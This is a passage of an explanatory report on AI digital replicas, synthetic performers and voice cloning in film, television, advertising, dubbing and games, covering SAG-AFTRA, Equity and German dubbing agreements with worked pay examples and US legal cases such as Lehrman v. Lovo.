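The studio also needs consent to use the replica in new material, and must give a "reasonably specific description" of the planned use. "Ruth meets her sister at the harbour" would probably be specific enough, but "any further scenes the studio requires" probably wouldn't.

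An actor can refuse to be scanned, but the studio can then hire somebody else. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Consent* (2024), a bulletin for members, confirms this and says producers were already making scans a condition of employment before the 2023 contract, only less openly. The contract gave actors advance notice, so they can decide before taking the job rather than on set. This is useful, but the right to refuse is much more valuable to a star the studio can't replace than to someone auditioning for two lines.

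The 2026 contract also requires a studio to have an "articulable business reason" for asking an actor for a scan, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). This may discourage studios from scanning a whole cast just in case the scans are useful later. But the protection isn't strong, because the studio doesn't automatically have to tell the actor its reason.

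Studios may not need scans for much longer. Under the 2023 definition, an employment-based replica required the actor's "physical participation". A studio that built a replica of Ruth from footage it had already shot could have argued that she hadn't participated in making it. But the replica wouldn't have counted as independently created, because the studio had hired her for the role. It might therefore have fit neither category.

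Under the new contract, a replica made from the film's own photography, without a scan, now counts as employment-based and carries the same protections. This is probably the most important change to the replica rules, since AI video tools can already work from ordinary pictures and footage.

### When the studio doesn't need consent

Under the 2023 terms, a studio can use a replica without further consent if the scene remains "substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded". Suppose the actor playing Ruth receives a script in which Ruth apologises for selling the house. After the shoot, a producer rewrites the scene so that Ruth blames Joan, and uses the actor's replica to deliver the new lines. The producer might claim that the scene is still "as scripted" because it follows the new script.

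Since July, a script counts only if the actor received it by the last day she performed the scene. The producer would now need her consent to change the apology into an accusation. Smaller changes could still cause arguments about the word "substantially".

Another exception covers work that studios have customarily done with digital effects. If Ruth fell from the ferry into a stormy sea, the studio could create the fall digitally without following the consent and pay rules for replicas, because filming it for real would seriously endanger the actor. The exception also applies when the audience can't recognise the performer, for example behind a mask.

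Consent continues after an actor's death unless the actor limited it. If the studio never obtained consent, it has to ask whoever legally represents the actor's rights, or the union if it can't identify or find that person.

### What four days of replica work pays

The minimum daily pay for an actor hired by the day is $1,283 through June 2027, according to the AMPTP's *2026-30 SAG-AFTRA Agreement Wage Tables* (2026). Suppose the actor playing Ruth works one day at that rate, and the studio then uses her replica in new scenes that would have taken her another four days.

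The studio owes her the daily rate for each of those four days, or $5,132. With her day on set, she earns $6,415. If the studio scans her on a separate day, it normally owes her another day's pay, for a total of $7,698. An actor who usually gets $3,000 a day would receive $12,000 for the replica's four days, because the contract uses the actor's own rate when it is higher than the minimum.

The studio could instead have hired her for a five-day week at a minimum of $4,456, which is $1,959 less than the minimum for one day on set plus four days of replica work. In this example, any saving from using the replica would have to come from not needing a set, a crew or a boat on those four days.

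The studio itself estimates how many days the work would have taken. It must act in good faith and use objective criteria, but if it settles on three days, the actor loses $1,283. She might find the estimate hard to dispute, since nobody filmed the scenes. It also leaves out overtime, which she might have earned if a real shoot had run late.

The replica's work also counts towards residuals. If a film's residuals are based on time worked and salary, her share would reflect both her day on set and the four replica days.

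Sometimes the studio owes nothing extra. If the actor's existing deal would have covered the four days in person, it covers the replica too. The studio also doesn't pay for using a replica to change a scene that the actor performed herself. The contract's example is moving an actor who was filmed in the front seat of a car to the back seat, so moving Ruth from the rail to a bench would presumably be free.

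Actors on "Schedule F" terms, which cover highly paid film actors on a flat fee, get no minimum payment for a replica either. They can bargain for one and are the actors best placed to do so.

Minimum pay is much lower on small films. The daily minimum under the union's ultra-low-budget agreement is $257, according to SAGindie's *SAG-AFTRA TV/Theatrical Contract Updates (2026)* (2026). At that rate, four days' pay would be $1,028.

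### Using a replica in another film

According to SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Principal Basics* (2024), a studio owns the replica it makes of an actor but can't use it without the actor's consent and, in most cases, further payment. To use the replica in a different film, the studio has to ask the actor again and negotiate payment. It can't get that consent in the original employment contract, because the clause would be too easy to slip in.

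As an exception, a studio planning a series of films, such as a trilogy, can ask the actor at the start for consent covering all of them if it describes the intended use in each. That consent applies to the later films only if the studio also hires the actor for them or she has died by the time they go into production.

The 2023 contract required an actor's consent for an independently created replica, along with payments into the union's benefit funds based on the actor's earnings, but it set no minimum fee. An unknown actor could have licensed a replica for $50. The 2026 contract sets the day rate as the minimum and adds residuals where a human performance would earn them.

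When a studio uses a replica in the film that employs the actor, it pays for each day of work the replica replaces. For a replica the studio brings in from outside, the Association of Talent Agents describes only a minimum payment at the day rate, with no link to the number of days. If that is how the clause works, four days of acting by an outside replica could cost as little as $1,283, a quarter of what Ruth's actor would get. A well-known actor would ask for far more, but the minimum is meant to protect actors who can't negotiate a higher fee.

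A studio doesn't need an actor's consent for an independently created replica if the First Amendment protects the use. The contract lists satire, parody, docudrama and biography as possible examples. It therefore gives little protection to an actor who objects to appearing as a character in someone else's life story, though the law might help.

### Strikes, security and sales

Replicas could weaken a strike by letting studios keep making new scenes while the actors stay away. The 2026 contract forbids studios from using a replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the actor could refuse to work. Uses that don't require consent still seem to be allowed, so a studio could perhaps repair a scene as scripted, but it couldn't use Ruth's replica to shoot the rest of the film.

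Studios must also give access to replicas only to people with a legitimate business need, and make commercially reasonable efforts to prevent theft and copying. If a studio sells a replica, it remains responsible for how the buyer treats the actor. It can pass on that responsibility only if the buyer accepts the contract's protections in writing and the union approves the buyer's finances. The union has 21 days to respond and can't unreasonably withhold approval. Without this rule, a studio might sell its replicas to a company with no assets, leaving actors unable to collect what they are owed.

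The new contract also requires consent before a replica dubs an actor into another language, for films that start shooting from July 2027.

### "Significant additional value"

The 2023 contract let a studio use a synthetic performer if it notified the union and bargained over it. In the new contract, studios also accept a principle "strongly favoring human performances" and promise that they don't intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role that a human would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. They also agree to a strict timetable for notice and bargaining.

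The studio has to show this value over both a digital replica and an actor on set. If it wants a synthetic Joan because the scene has her hanging from the ferry in a storm, the union can ask why it doesn't hire an actor and use a digital replica of her for that scene.

Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, thinks this comparison greatly narrows the use of Synthetics. In TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, he says replicas and synthetic performers can do nearly the same things. The main difference is that a union member must consent to a replica and be paid for it. If he is right, a studio will rarely be able to identify anything useful that only a Synthetic can provide.

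Crabtree-Ireland says a studio might be justified in using a synthetic performer to play a character who is herself artificial. For example, a film about an AI actress might have a good artistic reason to cast one. The studio has no such reason for Joan, who is an ordinary woman on a ferry.

However, the contract doesn't define "significant additional value". If the parties disagree, the union can take the studio to arbitration and seek damages, which may exceed what an actor would have earned in the role.

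### Does the clause protect actors?

Many people had expected SAG-AFTRA to ask for a simpler measure, nicknamed the "Tilly Tax" after Tilly Norwood. A studio that used a synthetic performer would have paid the equivalent of an actor's wages into a union fund. Two studio sources told TheWrap that the studios would not consider it because their use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical.

The union argues that the alternative will deter studios by creating uncertainty. Crabtree-Ireland expects notice, bargaining and possible arbitration to take about a month, which would be awkward for a production that has already booked its stages and crew. The studio might also have to pay damages, and it couldn't calculate the amount in advance.

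A levy might have been a weak deterrent because studios could easily have calculated it. If Joan's part took ten days at the minimum rate, the levy would have been $12,830, or about a quarter of one per cent of a $5 million budget. A studio might willingly pay that for a performer who is never ill and can reshoot a scene overnight. An open-ended claim and a public fight with the actors' union might deter it more.

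But a levy would also have been certain. The studio would have had to pay into the fund every time, and the union wouldn't have had to prove anything about artistic value. Under the actual clause, the union can seek larger damages but isn't guaranteed them. An arbitrator could award only Joan's wages, which is about what the levy would have cost, or could find that the Synthetic added enough value and award nothing.

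The wording gives studios several arguments for using synthetic performers. The summary of the deal doesn't exclude cost savings from what counts as value, so a studio might claim that the money it saved on Joan paid for a better storm. The clause also covers only roles that a human would otherwise play, so a producer who fills the ferry with 200 synthetic passengers could say that the production could never have afforded human ones.

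The definition of a Synthetic leaves a larger gap. On a literal reading, an AI-generated Joan stops being a Synthetic once a human voices her. The studio could hire an actor to record her lines for a day or two and generate her face and body with AI. The voice actor would earn union pay, but nobody would be paid for the physical performance, and the studio could argue that the "additional value" test didn't apply. The crew of *Gods Don't Give Gifts* worked much this way for artistic reasons.

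For leading parts in studio films, the union's case seems stronger for now. The wages saved on one actor are small compared with the cost of a delay, and studios can already use replicas without this dispute. The clause is less convincing for minor parts and crowds, where a studio can more easily say that it wouldn't have hired anyone. It also has to last until 2030, including a fourth year that the studios proposed, and by then synthetic performers may well offer something that replicas can't.

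Ivy Kagen Bierman, an entertainment lawyer at Loeb & Loeb, sees the vagueness as useful because it lets the two sides work out the rules on real projects and write more concrete terms next time. That is reasonable, but the actors in the early disputes will learn what the phrase means only as those disputes are resolved.

These terms bind only producers who have signed the contract. Even those studios can make microdramas on looser terms, with negotiable rates and not all the normal conditions. The union can put pressure on other producers through its membership rules, which forbid members from letting their replicas perform in non-union productions of the kinds its contracts cover. This may keep replicas of famous actors out of such productions, but it can't stop a producer from creating a synthetic performer.

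### Commercials

Advertisers have accepted something close to the levy that the studios refused. SAG-AFTRA's three-year contract with the Joint Policy Committee, which represents advertisers and their agencies, runs until the end of March 2028 (SAG-AFTRA, 2025).

For each commercial that uses a replica in place of an in-person performance, the advertiser pays the actor 1.5 times the minimum session fee, which is the fee for making a commercial. The actor also earns the usual fees each time the advertiser buys another period of use, though the advertiser can set one of the session fees against these. The basic fee is therefore higher for a replica than for an in-person performance, whereas in film the studio pays for the days of work the replica saved.

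The commercials contract also explains what a "reasonably specific description" means, with the example of an advert for light yogurt. An actor agrees that her replica may float through a house to show how light the yogurt is. The advertiser may later show the replica on a magic carpet without asking her again, because that is still a kind of floating, but may not show it meditating on a mountain. The advertiser may change the colour of her shirt, but not her eyes or her accent.

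An advertiser can get advance consent for future adverts, but only for the same product line and only if production begins while it still has the right to run the original, a period of up to 24 months. Once that right ends, it must delete the replica, unless the actor agrees to let it keep one, and confirm the deletion in writing within 90 days. The published changes to the film contract include no similar requirement, so a film studio can keep a replica for decades, even if it needs permission to use it.

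The contract bars advertisers from using synthetic performers "primarily or materially for reasons of economy", a restriction the film deal does not include. An advertiser that breaks this rule owes the union's health and pension plans everything a human would have earned.

When a permitted synthetic performer appears alongside at least one human lead, the advertiser owes 1.5 session fees plus benefit contributions. The sentence setting out this rule leaves it unclear whether the advertiser also owes the fees for repeated use or only the contributions calculated on them. The summary by DLA Piper (2025) keeps nearly the same wording, so it doesn't settle the question.

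A year of use on streaming platforms costs $10,000 per performer, and the contributions on that sum, at the standard rate of 23.5%, would be $2,350. If the advertiser owes only the contributions, a synthetic performer could still be much cheaper than a person in a long-running advert.

The fixed payment doesn't apply to adverts with no humans. For these, the advertiser and the union must negotiate in good faith over the advertiser's contribution, "if any". An advertiser might therefore pay nothing for replacing both actors in an advert, even though it would owe a fixed sum for replacing only one.

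The contract is stricter about how advertisers create synthetic performers. If they use an actor's name, picture or recording in the prompt, they need that actor's consent and must pay at least one session fee, so an actor could be paid even if the character doesn't look like her.

### Equity's deal in Britain

British actors reached this stage later, in November 2026, when the performers' union Equity announced a three-year offer from Pact, the trade body for British producers. C21Media's *Union Equity secures UK-first AI protections for performers* (2026) reports that Equity described the offer's terms as the first collective AI protections in British film and television.

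Under the offer, producers would need an actor's permission for each project in which they use the actor's digital replica, and could no longer rely on "blanket consent", according to Cedar News' *Actors in UK to get more rights over their ‘digital replicas’* (2026). A producer who scans an actor for one series would probably have to ask again before using the scan in another. American actors have had a similar right since 2023.

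Equity members voted for possible industrial action in support of their demands, according to a statement by general secretary Paul Fleming, quoted in full in *Equity secures AI protections for performers* (Creamer, 2026). Fleming calls the result "the best AI provisions in the business". That is a large claim, since the American contracts specify fees for replicas and let the union seek damages over Synthetics. Published accounts of the British offer describe consent and a commitment to prioritise human creativity, but no separate fee for a replica's work.

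The proposed Pact film and TV deals would raise minimum fees on films with budgets above £50 million by 24.1% over three years, with 17% in the first, according to EconoTimes' *UK Equity Members Covered by Pact Film and TV Deals to Vote* (2026). Almost 8,000 Equity members could vote on the package until 30 November, and the union recommended that they accept it.

Equity members also voted for a separate agreement in Wales on pay and AI for programmes commissioned by the Welsh-language broadcaster S4C, according to Morning Star's *Equity agrees major new television deal in Wales on pay and AI*.

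## Which voice work is passing to AI?

Replacing only an actor's voice is cheaper than generating a whole performance and harder to notice. AI voices have spread furthest in jobs that need little acting, such as plain narration and incidental lines in games, and in dubs that nobody had planned to pay for. People still voice the leading roles in studio animation. The biggest dispute is over the dubbing of new films and series, where the actor on screen and the actor who would have dubbed them can have opposite interests.

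### How software clones a voice

A voice-cloning system starts with a speech model that has learned, from recordings of many speakers, how written words correspond to sounds. The user adds a recording of the person to be copied, and the software reduces it to numbers that describe the voice, including its pitch, resonance and accent. The model then predicts how a new line of text would sound in that voice and turns the prediction into audio. A few minutes of clean speech can be enough, but longer recordings usually give a closer copy, especially if they include whispering or shouting.

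When the model works from text alone, it also supplies the delivery. An editor can ask for a hesitation before "sold", but may have to generate the line many times to get a good version. When the model works from another performer's reading (voice conversion), it keeps that person's timing and emphasis. If a colleague performs Ruth's ruined line this way, a person has still acted it, though the audience thinks that person is Ruth.

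In short recordings, listeners judge cloned voices to be human almost as often as real ones. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan et al., 2025) reports rates of 58% for cloned voices and 62% for real ones, compared with 41% for AI voices that weren't modelled on a particular person. The tools have improved since. But an actor has to do more than sound human, and a test with short clips can't show whether a cloned voice could hold an audience through a confession scene.

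### How an AI dub is made

| Step | What the software does | What people decide or correct |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription | Writes down the dialogue, with the speaker and timing of each line | Misheard names, people talking over each other |
| Translation | Drafts the lines in the new language | Jokes, tone, how formally characters address each other |
| Timing | Shortens or stretches lines to fit the picture | Which word should fall on which look |
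| Synthesis | Speaks the lines in a cloned or invented voice | Delivery, pronunciation, the choice of take |
| Lip adjustment | Redraws the mouth to match the new speech | Visible errors, and whether to alter the face at all |

It is hard to match a translated line to the timing of the original. Suppose Ruth confesses, "I sold Mum's house", which has four syllables. A direct German translation, "Ich habe Mamas Haus verkauft", has eight. "Das Haus ist weg" ("The house is gone") has four, but it leaves out what Ruth is confessing, that she sold it.

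Word order causes another problem. In English, "sold" is the second word, and Joan might flinch as she hears it. In the German sentence, "verkauft" comes last, so Joan would flinch before hearing the news. Lip adjustment can make Ruth's mouth fit the longer line, but it doesn't change when Joan reacts. A good dubbing writer would notice this and rewrite the line. Software might too, if somebody has set it up to consider both actors' faces as well as the text.

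Some productions use AI only to match the actors' lips to the dubbed dialogue. The cast of the Swedish science fiction film *Watch the Skies* re-recorded their own parts in English, and AI altered their lips to match. The film opened in about 110 American cinemas in May 2025. This method suits actors who speak the second language well. Few American actors could do the same in German, Korean and Polish, so a studio that wants to keep an actor's voice in every market will probably have to clone it.

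### Narration, minor roles, dubs, cartoons and games

Narration is the easiest of these jobs to automate. A narrator doesn't have to match lip movements or react to a scene partner, and many factual programmes need only a clear, steady reading. Audible, Amazon's audiobook company, announced in May 2025 that it would offer publishers more than 100 AI voices in four languages. Many audiobook narrators also narrate documentaries and corporate films. Famous narrators are less likely to be replaced, because part of the audience comes to hear them.

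AI's use is hardest to measure in minor roles. Productions rarely credit the actor who voices a deckhand shouting "Cast off!", so few viewers would ask whether a person or AI recorded the line. Each replacement saves little, but a long series has hundreds of such lines, and they give new voice actors a way into the profession.

Amazon has run the best-known trial of AI dubbing. In March 2025 it began AI-aided dubbing, with human checks, on 12 licensed films and series that had no dub. In late 2025 it added English AI dubs to several anime titles, including *Banana Fish*. Viewers shared clips of flat voices in violent and emotional scenes, voice actors objected, and Amazon withdrew the English tracks within days. Fans of *Banana Fish* had waited since 2018 for an English dub by human actors, and they were unhappy with the AI version even though it arguably took nobody's job. The complaints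 are good evidence that those dubs were bad, but weaker evidence about AI dubbing in general, because viewers who don't mind a dub have no reason to post clips of it.

Lead voice roles in animation are better protected from AI because animators usually work from the finished recording, so a pause or a cracked word can shape the character's facial expression. A voice added afterwards can't shape the animation this way. Small productions have sometimes used AI voices anyway, as *DreadClub* did for its whole cast.

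Children's roles may be more exposed to AI than adults', because a child's voice changes within a few years and a replica would let a long-running cartoon keep a character's original voice. Knapp (2026) reported in *UK Agents and Actors Rally Against AI Clauses in Contracts* that, by June 2026, more than 900 people in Britain had signed an open letter condemning AI clauses in child voice actors' contracts. A young child who signs away their voice does so through a parent, and might object when older.

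Games have more use for synthetic speech than films do, because players make unpredictable choices and the characters have to respond. The shooter *Arc Raiders* (2025) used text-to-speech for some of its short functional lines, built from the voices of actors hired for the purpose. A game can also generate speech during play, which no actor could record in advance.

### The 2026 dubbing clause

Under SAG-AFTRA's 2023 film and television contract, a studio could use an actor's digital replica to speak the part in another language without the actor's consent. According to the Association of Talent Agents, the 2026 contract requires consent for this on productions that start principal photography on or after 1 July 2027.

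Whether the clause applies depends on when filming starts, regardless of when the film is dubbed. If the ferry film begins shooting on 30 June 2027, the studio could clone Ruth's voice for a Spanish dub in 2029 without asking the actor who plays her. If shooting begins a day later, the studio has to ask. Everything shot under the old rule presumably stays under it, so the clause doesn't cover most of a streaming service's catalogue.

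The actor playing Ruth gains from this because she can refuse to have her voice used for lines in a language she doesn't speak, or ask for money in return for agreeing. The agents' summary describes no fixed fee, so her payment will depend on how much the studio wants her voice.

Katrin, a hypothetical German actor, would normally dub Ruth. If Ruth's actor consents, the studio can release a German version in Ruth's own voice, and Katrin loses the job. Katrin isn't a party to the American contract, so the studio doesn't have to consult or pay her. Ruth's actor is more likely to consent if she negotiates better terms.

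A refusal wouldn't necessarily save Katrin's job either. The studio could use an invented German voice that resembles neither woman. The dubbing clause doesn't seem to cover such a voice, because it wouldn't be a replica. The voice may not count as a Synthetic either, because the contract limits that term to roles for which the studio has hired no human, and the studio hired someone to play Ruth. The union might well dispute this reading, but it would be defending its own member's role, and Katrin needs her own agreement.

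### German dubbing actors and Netflix

German dubbing actors do have an agreement with Netflix, and they have spent 2026 arguing about it. The actors' union, the Bundesverband Schauspiel (BFFS), negotiated the AI terms and set them out in full in its *Netflix-KI-Regelung Synchron-Schauspiel* (2025). Netflix may digitally edit Katrin's recordings as long as the dialogue stays substantially as recorded or scripted. It needs her separate and express consent before it uses a recognisable copy of her voice for a role she wasn't hired to play. The same goes for a synthetic voice made from her recordings, even if nobody could recognise her in it.

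The trouble comes from a later paragraph, in which the actor gives any consent Netflix needs to use the recordings to optimise and improve its AI systems. Many actors take this to mean training, though the paragraph doesn't use that word. The agreement also states that the separate consent rules are unaffected.

These provisions are hard to reconcile. Suppose Netflix improves a speech system with recordings by Katrin and 500 colleagues, then uses it to generate a new voice for a policeman in another series. Netflix needs consent from all 501 people if it made that voice "using" their recordings, and from none of them if it didn't. Katrin's own voice would be protected either way, but the system could still take over work that she and her colleagues used to do.

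The smaller Verband Deutscher Sprecher:innen (VDS), an association of professional voice actors, opposes the clause. Voice actor Vivien Faber said colleagues had been turning down Netflix jobs since the start of January, according to heise's *Dispute over AI clause*. By 3 February, a VDS spokesperson was describing a grassroots boycott (Reuters, *German voice actors boycott Netflix over AI training concerns*, 2026). Netflix replied in a letter that the concerns rested on a "misunderstanding" of how it meant to use the recordings, The Express Tribune (2026) reported.

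The union then came out against the boycott. heise's *Netflix Dubbing* describes a legal opinion from each side. The law firm Spirit Legal, working for the VDS, found central clauses invalid or unlawful. The copyright scholar Artur-Axel Wandtke, working for the BFFS, replied that this opinion rested on false legal premises and that the agreement improved the actors' position. The BFFS has over 4,300 members and the VDS fewer than 700, but the BFFS represents actors of all kinds, so its larger membership doesn't show what most dubbing actors think.

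The BFFS warned that actors who refused to sign would lose their roles, and some have. tv-media's *Ärger mit Netflix* reports that Natascha Geisler was Jennifer Lopez's German voice until she refused to sign an AI clause. *Netflix schafft sich ab* (Peters, 2026) reports that Netflix replaced German voices in *Lupin* and *The Diplomat* in November because of the dispute. German viewers are likely to notice the change because they are used to hearing the same voice for a star from film to film.

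The boycott has left some Netflix titles without a German soundtrack, 林 (2026) reports in *Netflix調高德語配音分潤 未設防AI訓練再掀產業爭議*. This is awkward for Netflix because its non-English titles reach most of their audience through dubs and subtitles. Those titles made up over a third of all Netflix viewing in the second half of 2025, according to a company report quoted in Slator's *German Voice Actors Challenge Netflix Over AI Dubbing* (2026).

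A new pay agreement between Netflix and the BFFS takes effect on 1 January 2027. It raises the yearly pot for successful titles from €475,000 to €750,000, and Netflix will pay pension contributions on the German dubs it commissions. The voice cast of the year's most successful series would share about €71,000, according to Schock (2026), in *Netflix zahlt Sprechern mehr, der KI-Streit bleibt*. If thirty actors split that equally, each would get less than €2,400, a welcome bonus but small compensation for an actor who expects to lose a career to AI.

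The agreement does not change the training clause. *Netflix unter Druck* (Hesse, 2026) reports that the VDS is supporting a data protection complaint by several actors in Berlin and has asked Germany's cartel office to examine whether Netflix is abusing its market position. According to medianet's *Deutsche Stimme von Jason Momoa will wegen KI-Training Netflix klagen* (2026), Matti Klemm, the German voice of Jason Momoa, also plans to sue the company.

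The BFFS is right that a few hundred actors can't stop Netflix from recasting them, and that without its agreement they would have no contractual AI terms at all. But the VDS has the stronger argument on consent, because requiring an actor's permission to use their voice gives little protection against a system that doesn't depend on any particular voice.

### American animation and game contracts

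American voice actors in animation have somewhat stronger terms. On 29 October 2026, SAG-AFTRA announced that members had ratified the Television Animation Agreement and its basic-cable counterpart, with about 95% in favour. Ray reports that both run until 30 June 2030 and raise wages by a total of 12.6%. According to *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections* (Lang, 2026), the television agreement adopts the AI improvements from the union's 2026 live-action contracts and keeps its animation-specific terms. Those improvements presumably include the dubbing clause.

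SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. for TV Animation* (2025) lists the animation terms in the previous contract, under which a replica doesn't have to sound like the actor's natural voice to qualify for protection. Otherwise, a studio could copy the voice an actor uses for a cartoon squirrel and say that it hadn't copied the actor. The German agreement defines a replica by the performer's "natural and recognisable" voice, so it might not cover a cloned character voice.

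The studio must also notify the union and bargain if it generates a synthetic voice for any character, human or not. The equivalent live-action rule covers only characters who pass for human, so it would not cover talking cars. Anyone who puts a performer's name into a prompt needs that performer's consent.

If a studio digitally alters an actor's animation performance into a foreign language, the actor is eligible for residuals from that version. An American actor can therefore be paid for a dub that an actor abroad might have recorded.

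Game performers won their terms through a strike that lasted nearly a year. The union suspended the strike in June 2025 after a tentative deal, as Michigan Public's *Performers and video game companies reach deal that ends nearly yearlong strike* (2025) reported. In July, members ratified the agreement, which runs until 31 October 2028. According to Technology Law's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*, a company needs written consent, with a reasonably specific description of the use, before it makes a voice replica from an actor's union work. In that description, the company has to say whether the game will generate speech in real time and whether the replica may have to use profanity or racial slurs.

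The game company pays the actor for a replica's speech by the line, at roughly ten words a line. If the replica speaks 5,000 new words, the company pays for about 500 lines. This avoids the guesswork in the film contract, where the studio estimates how many days the work would have taken. Within 90 days of a game's release, the company must also report which characters used a replica and how it worked out the pay. For most uses, it can't get the actor's consent for future games when it first hires them.

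Minimum pay rose by 15.17% when the contract was ratified, and three later increases of 3% bring the total rise to about 26% by November 2027. Ordinary processing such as noise reduction and pitch adjustment needs no extra consent. Replicas made from non-union recordings, or by prompting a model with a performer's name, fall under separate rules that still require consent and bargaining in most cases.

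### Actors who license their own voices

Some actors are selling AI copies of their own voices. In November 2025 the voice-software company ElevenLabs announced deals with Michael Caine and Matthew McConaughey. It added Caine's voice to a marketplace where companies can ask to use it. McConaughey, also an investor in ElevenLabs, planned a Spanish audio version of his newsletter in his own voice. Neither man's fee is public.

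In a union film, an actor who licenses an existing voice replica for a new role should get at least the $1,283 day rate. A share of the profits, like the one the makers of *Dreams of Violets* offered, might be worth a great deal or nothing.

A voice replica can affect other performers even when the actor it copies has consented. James Earl Jones agreed before his death to let software recreate his Darth Vader voice. In May 2025, with his family's support, the game *Fortnite* introduced a Vader who could converse with players in that voice. SAG-AFTRA filed an unfair labour practice charge the same month. The union accepted that performers and their estates may license replicas, but objected that the game company had replaced union work without bargaining. Other actors, who were in Katrin's position, had been voicing Vader in games for years.

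Less famous actors can lose work to their own voice clones. ElevenLabs also lets ordinary contributors add their voices to its library and pays them according to how much customers use them. For a narrator with few bookings, that may be easy extra income. A busy narrator has to consider that each client who uses the clone might otherwise have paid for a session.

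## What legal rights do people have over their face and voice?

A union contract protects the actor playing Ruth only from the companies that signed it. If a stranger clones her voice, she has to rely on the law, and no US federal law gives people a general right to control their face or voice. Many states offer some protection, mostly against advertisers. A bill called the NO FAKES Act would create a national right, but it has been pending before the full Senate since June 2026.

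### Copyright and the right of publicity

Copyright protects things that people create and fix in a lasting form, such as photographs, scripts and recordings. It doesn't cover Ruth's face, because a face isn't a created work. The photographer usually owns a picture of it and the studio owns the film, so the actor may have the weakest copyright claim of anyone involved.

Cindy Lee Garcia took a small part in what she thought was an adventure film. The film-maker dubbed over her lines with an insult to the Prophet Muhammad and put the result on YouTube, and she received death threats. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that she had no copyright in her five-second performance, so she couldn't use copyright law to have the film taken down.

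Similarly, the owner of a sound recording can stop people from copying its sounds, but not from imitating them. A cloned voice speaks new lines, so its output usually doesn't legally count as a copy of the recording.

The right of publicity partly fills this gap. In many US states, it lets people control commercial use of their name, face or voice. In the best-known voice case, decided in 1988, Bette Midler had declined to take part in a Ford car advert. Ford's advertising agency had permission to use the song and hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her. The appeals court agreed that a voice can't be copyrighted but let Midler sue because the agency had taken something that belonged to her.

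The use of a person's likeness is harder to challenge in a film than in an advert, because American courts give drama wide free-speech protection even when it is sold for profit. In 2018, Olivia de Havilland lost her case over the television series *Feud*, in which another actor played her without her permission. A court might well give a digital replica less protection than an actor's impersonation.

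The protection also varies by state. In July 2024 the Copyright Office found that many of these laws were too narrow to cover every use of a digital replica, according to HHR Art Law's *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025).

### Two voice actors against Lovo

In 2019 and 2020 the voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage took jobs through the freelance site Fiverr. Their clients turned out to be employees of Lovo, an AI voice company, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo Inc* (2025). By the actors' account, as reported in Tushnet's *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP* (2025), Lovo paid Lehrman $1,200 and assured him the recordings were for "research purposes only". The actors say it paid Sage $400 for what it described as test scripts for radio adverts that nobody outside the company would hear.

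They later listened to a podcast about the Hollywood strikes and heard a narrator who sounded exactly like Lehrman. Lovo was selling his voice to subscribers as "Kyle Snow" and hers as "Sally Coleman".

The actors sued, and Lovo asked the court to dismiss the whole case. In *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (Oetken, 2025), the judge wrote that the case involved "difficult questions, some of first impression". At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' account is true, so the July 2025 ruling shows which legal arguments can work for a cloned voice but doesn't establish that Lovo did anything wrong.

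| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Survived | Lovo had allegedly promised to use the recordings only for research or internal tests |
| New York right of publicity | Survived | The law can cover a recognisable voice clone, even one sold under an invented name |
| New York consumer protection | Partly survived | Lovo allegedly told customers that they could use the voices commercially without restriction |
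| Copyright, for playing Sage's own recording in promotions | Survived | Lovo allegedly used the recording itself |
| Copyright, for training on the recordings | Failed, but the actors could try again | The complaint didn't explain what training involves |
| Copyright, for what the clones say | Failed | New speech doesn't duplicate the recorded sounds |
| Federal trademark and false advertising | Failed | The voices were the product on sale, not a brand name for it |
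| Fraud | Failed | It mostly repeated the contract claim, and the actors hadn't properly shown their losses |

The trademark claim failed partly because, if Lehrman could treat his voice as a brand, he might be able to sue a new actor who happened to sound like him. That is a good reason to be careful with any right over a voice, since many people naturally sound alike.

The publicity ruling is the most useful part for performers. New York has had a separate law on digital replicas of dead performers since 2021, and Lovo argued that the state must therefore have meant to leave out living ones. HHR Art Law had read the statute similarly in January 2025, so the actors were not certain to win on this point. The judge rejected Lovo's argument and also held that giving the voices made-up names did not defeat the claim.

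But New York's law covers only advertising and trade. Lovo had used the voices to promote its software, which was enough for the claim to proceed. Tushnet doubts that selling the cloned voice itself counts as "trade" under earlier New York cases. If she's right, a customer who used Kyle Snow to narrate a documentary might owe Lehrman nothing, as long as the documentary's adverts didn't use the voice.

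The actors filed a new version of their complaint on 31 July 2025, and both sides had until 20 January 2026 to finish gathering facts, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a site that tracks AI lawsuits.

### Replica clauses in California and New York

Lovo had no contract that allowed it to clone anyone. A more careful company would put a clause allowing digital replicas in the actor's contract. California and New York have had laws against the worst of these clauses since 1 January 2025.

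California's AB 2602 makes a replica clause unenforceable if three conditions are all met. First, the clause lets the company use a replica for work the performer would otherwise have done in person. Second, it doesn't give a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. Third, the performer had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights, with the terms set out clearly in the contract, nor a union whose agreement covers replicas. New York's law uses much the same test.

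Suppose Ruth's actor makes a non-union film and signs a clause that lets the producer use her "digital likeness for any purpose, forever". If she had no lawyer, the producer can't enforce the clause to create a new performance. The clause could be enforceable, despite being vague, if her lawyer negotiated the deal and the terms were clear. The statute still protects an actor who had only an agent.

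The California law also applies to old contracts, because coverage depends on when the company makes the new performance. An actor who signed away all their rights in 1998 may be able to stop a replica made in 2027.

These laws don't set a fee or void the rest of the contract. They also don't apply to anyone who never had a contract with the performer.

### What the NO FAKES Act would create

The NO FAKES Act (Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe Act) is also meant to deal with strangers. Its main sponsors are the Democrat Chris Coons and the Republican Marsha Blackburn. The version introduced in May 2026, S. 4591, is the fourth in roughly three years, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). The House has a matching bill.

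Coons and Blackburn set out the terms in a replacement text, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026). It fits press descriptions of what the committee adopted in June, though the version sent to the full Senate may differ in details.

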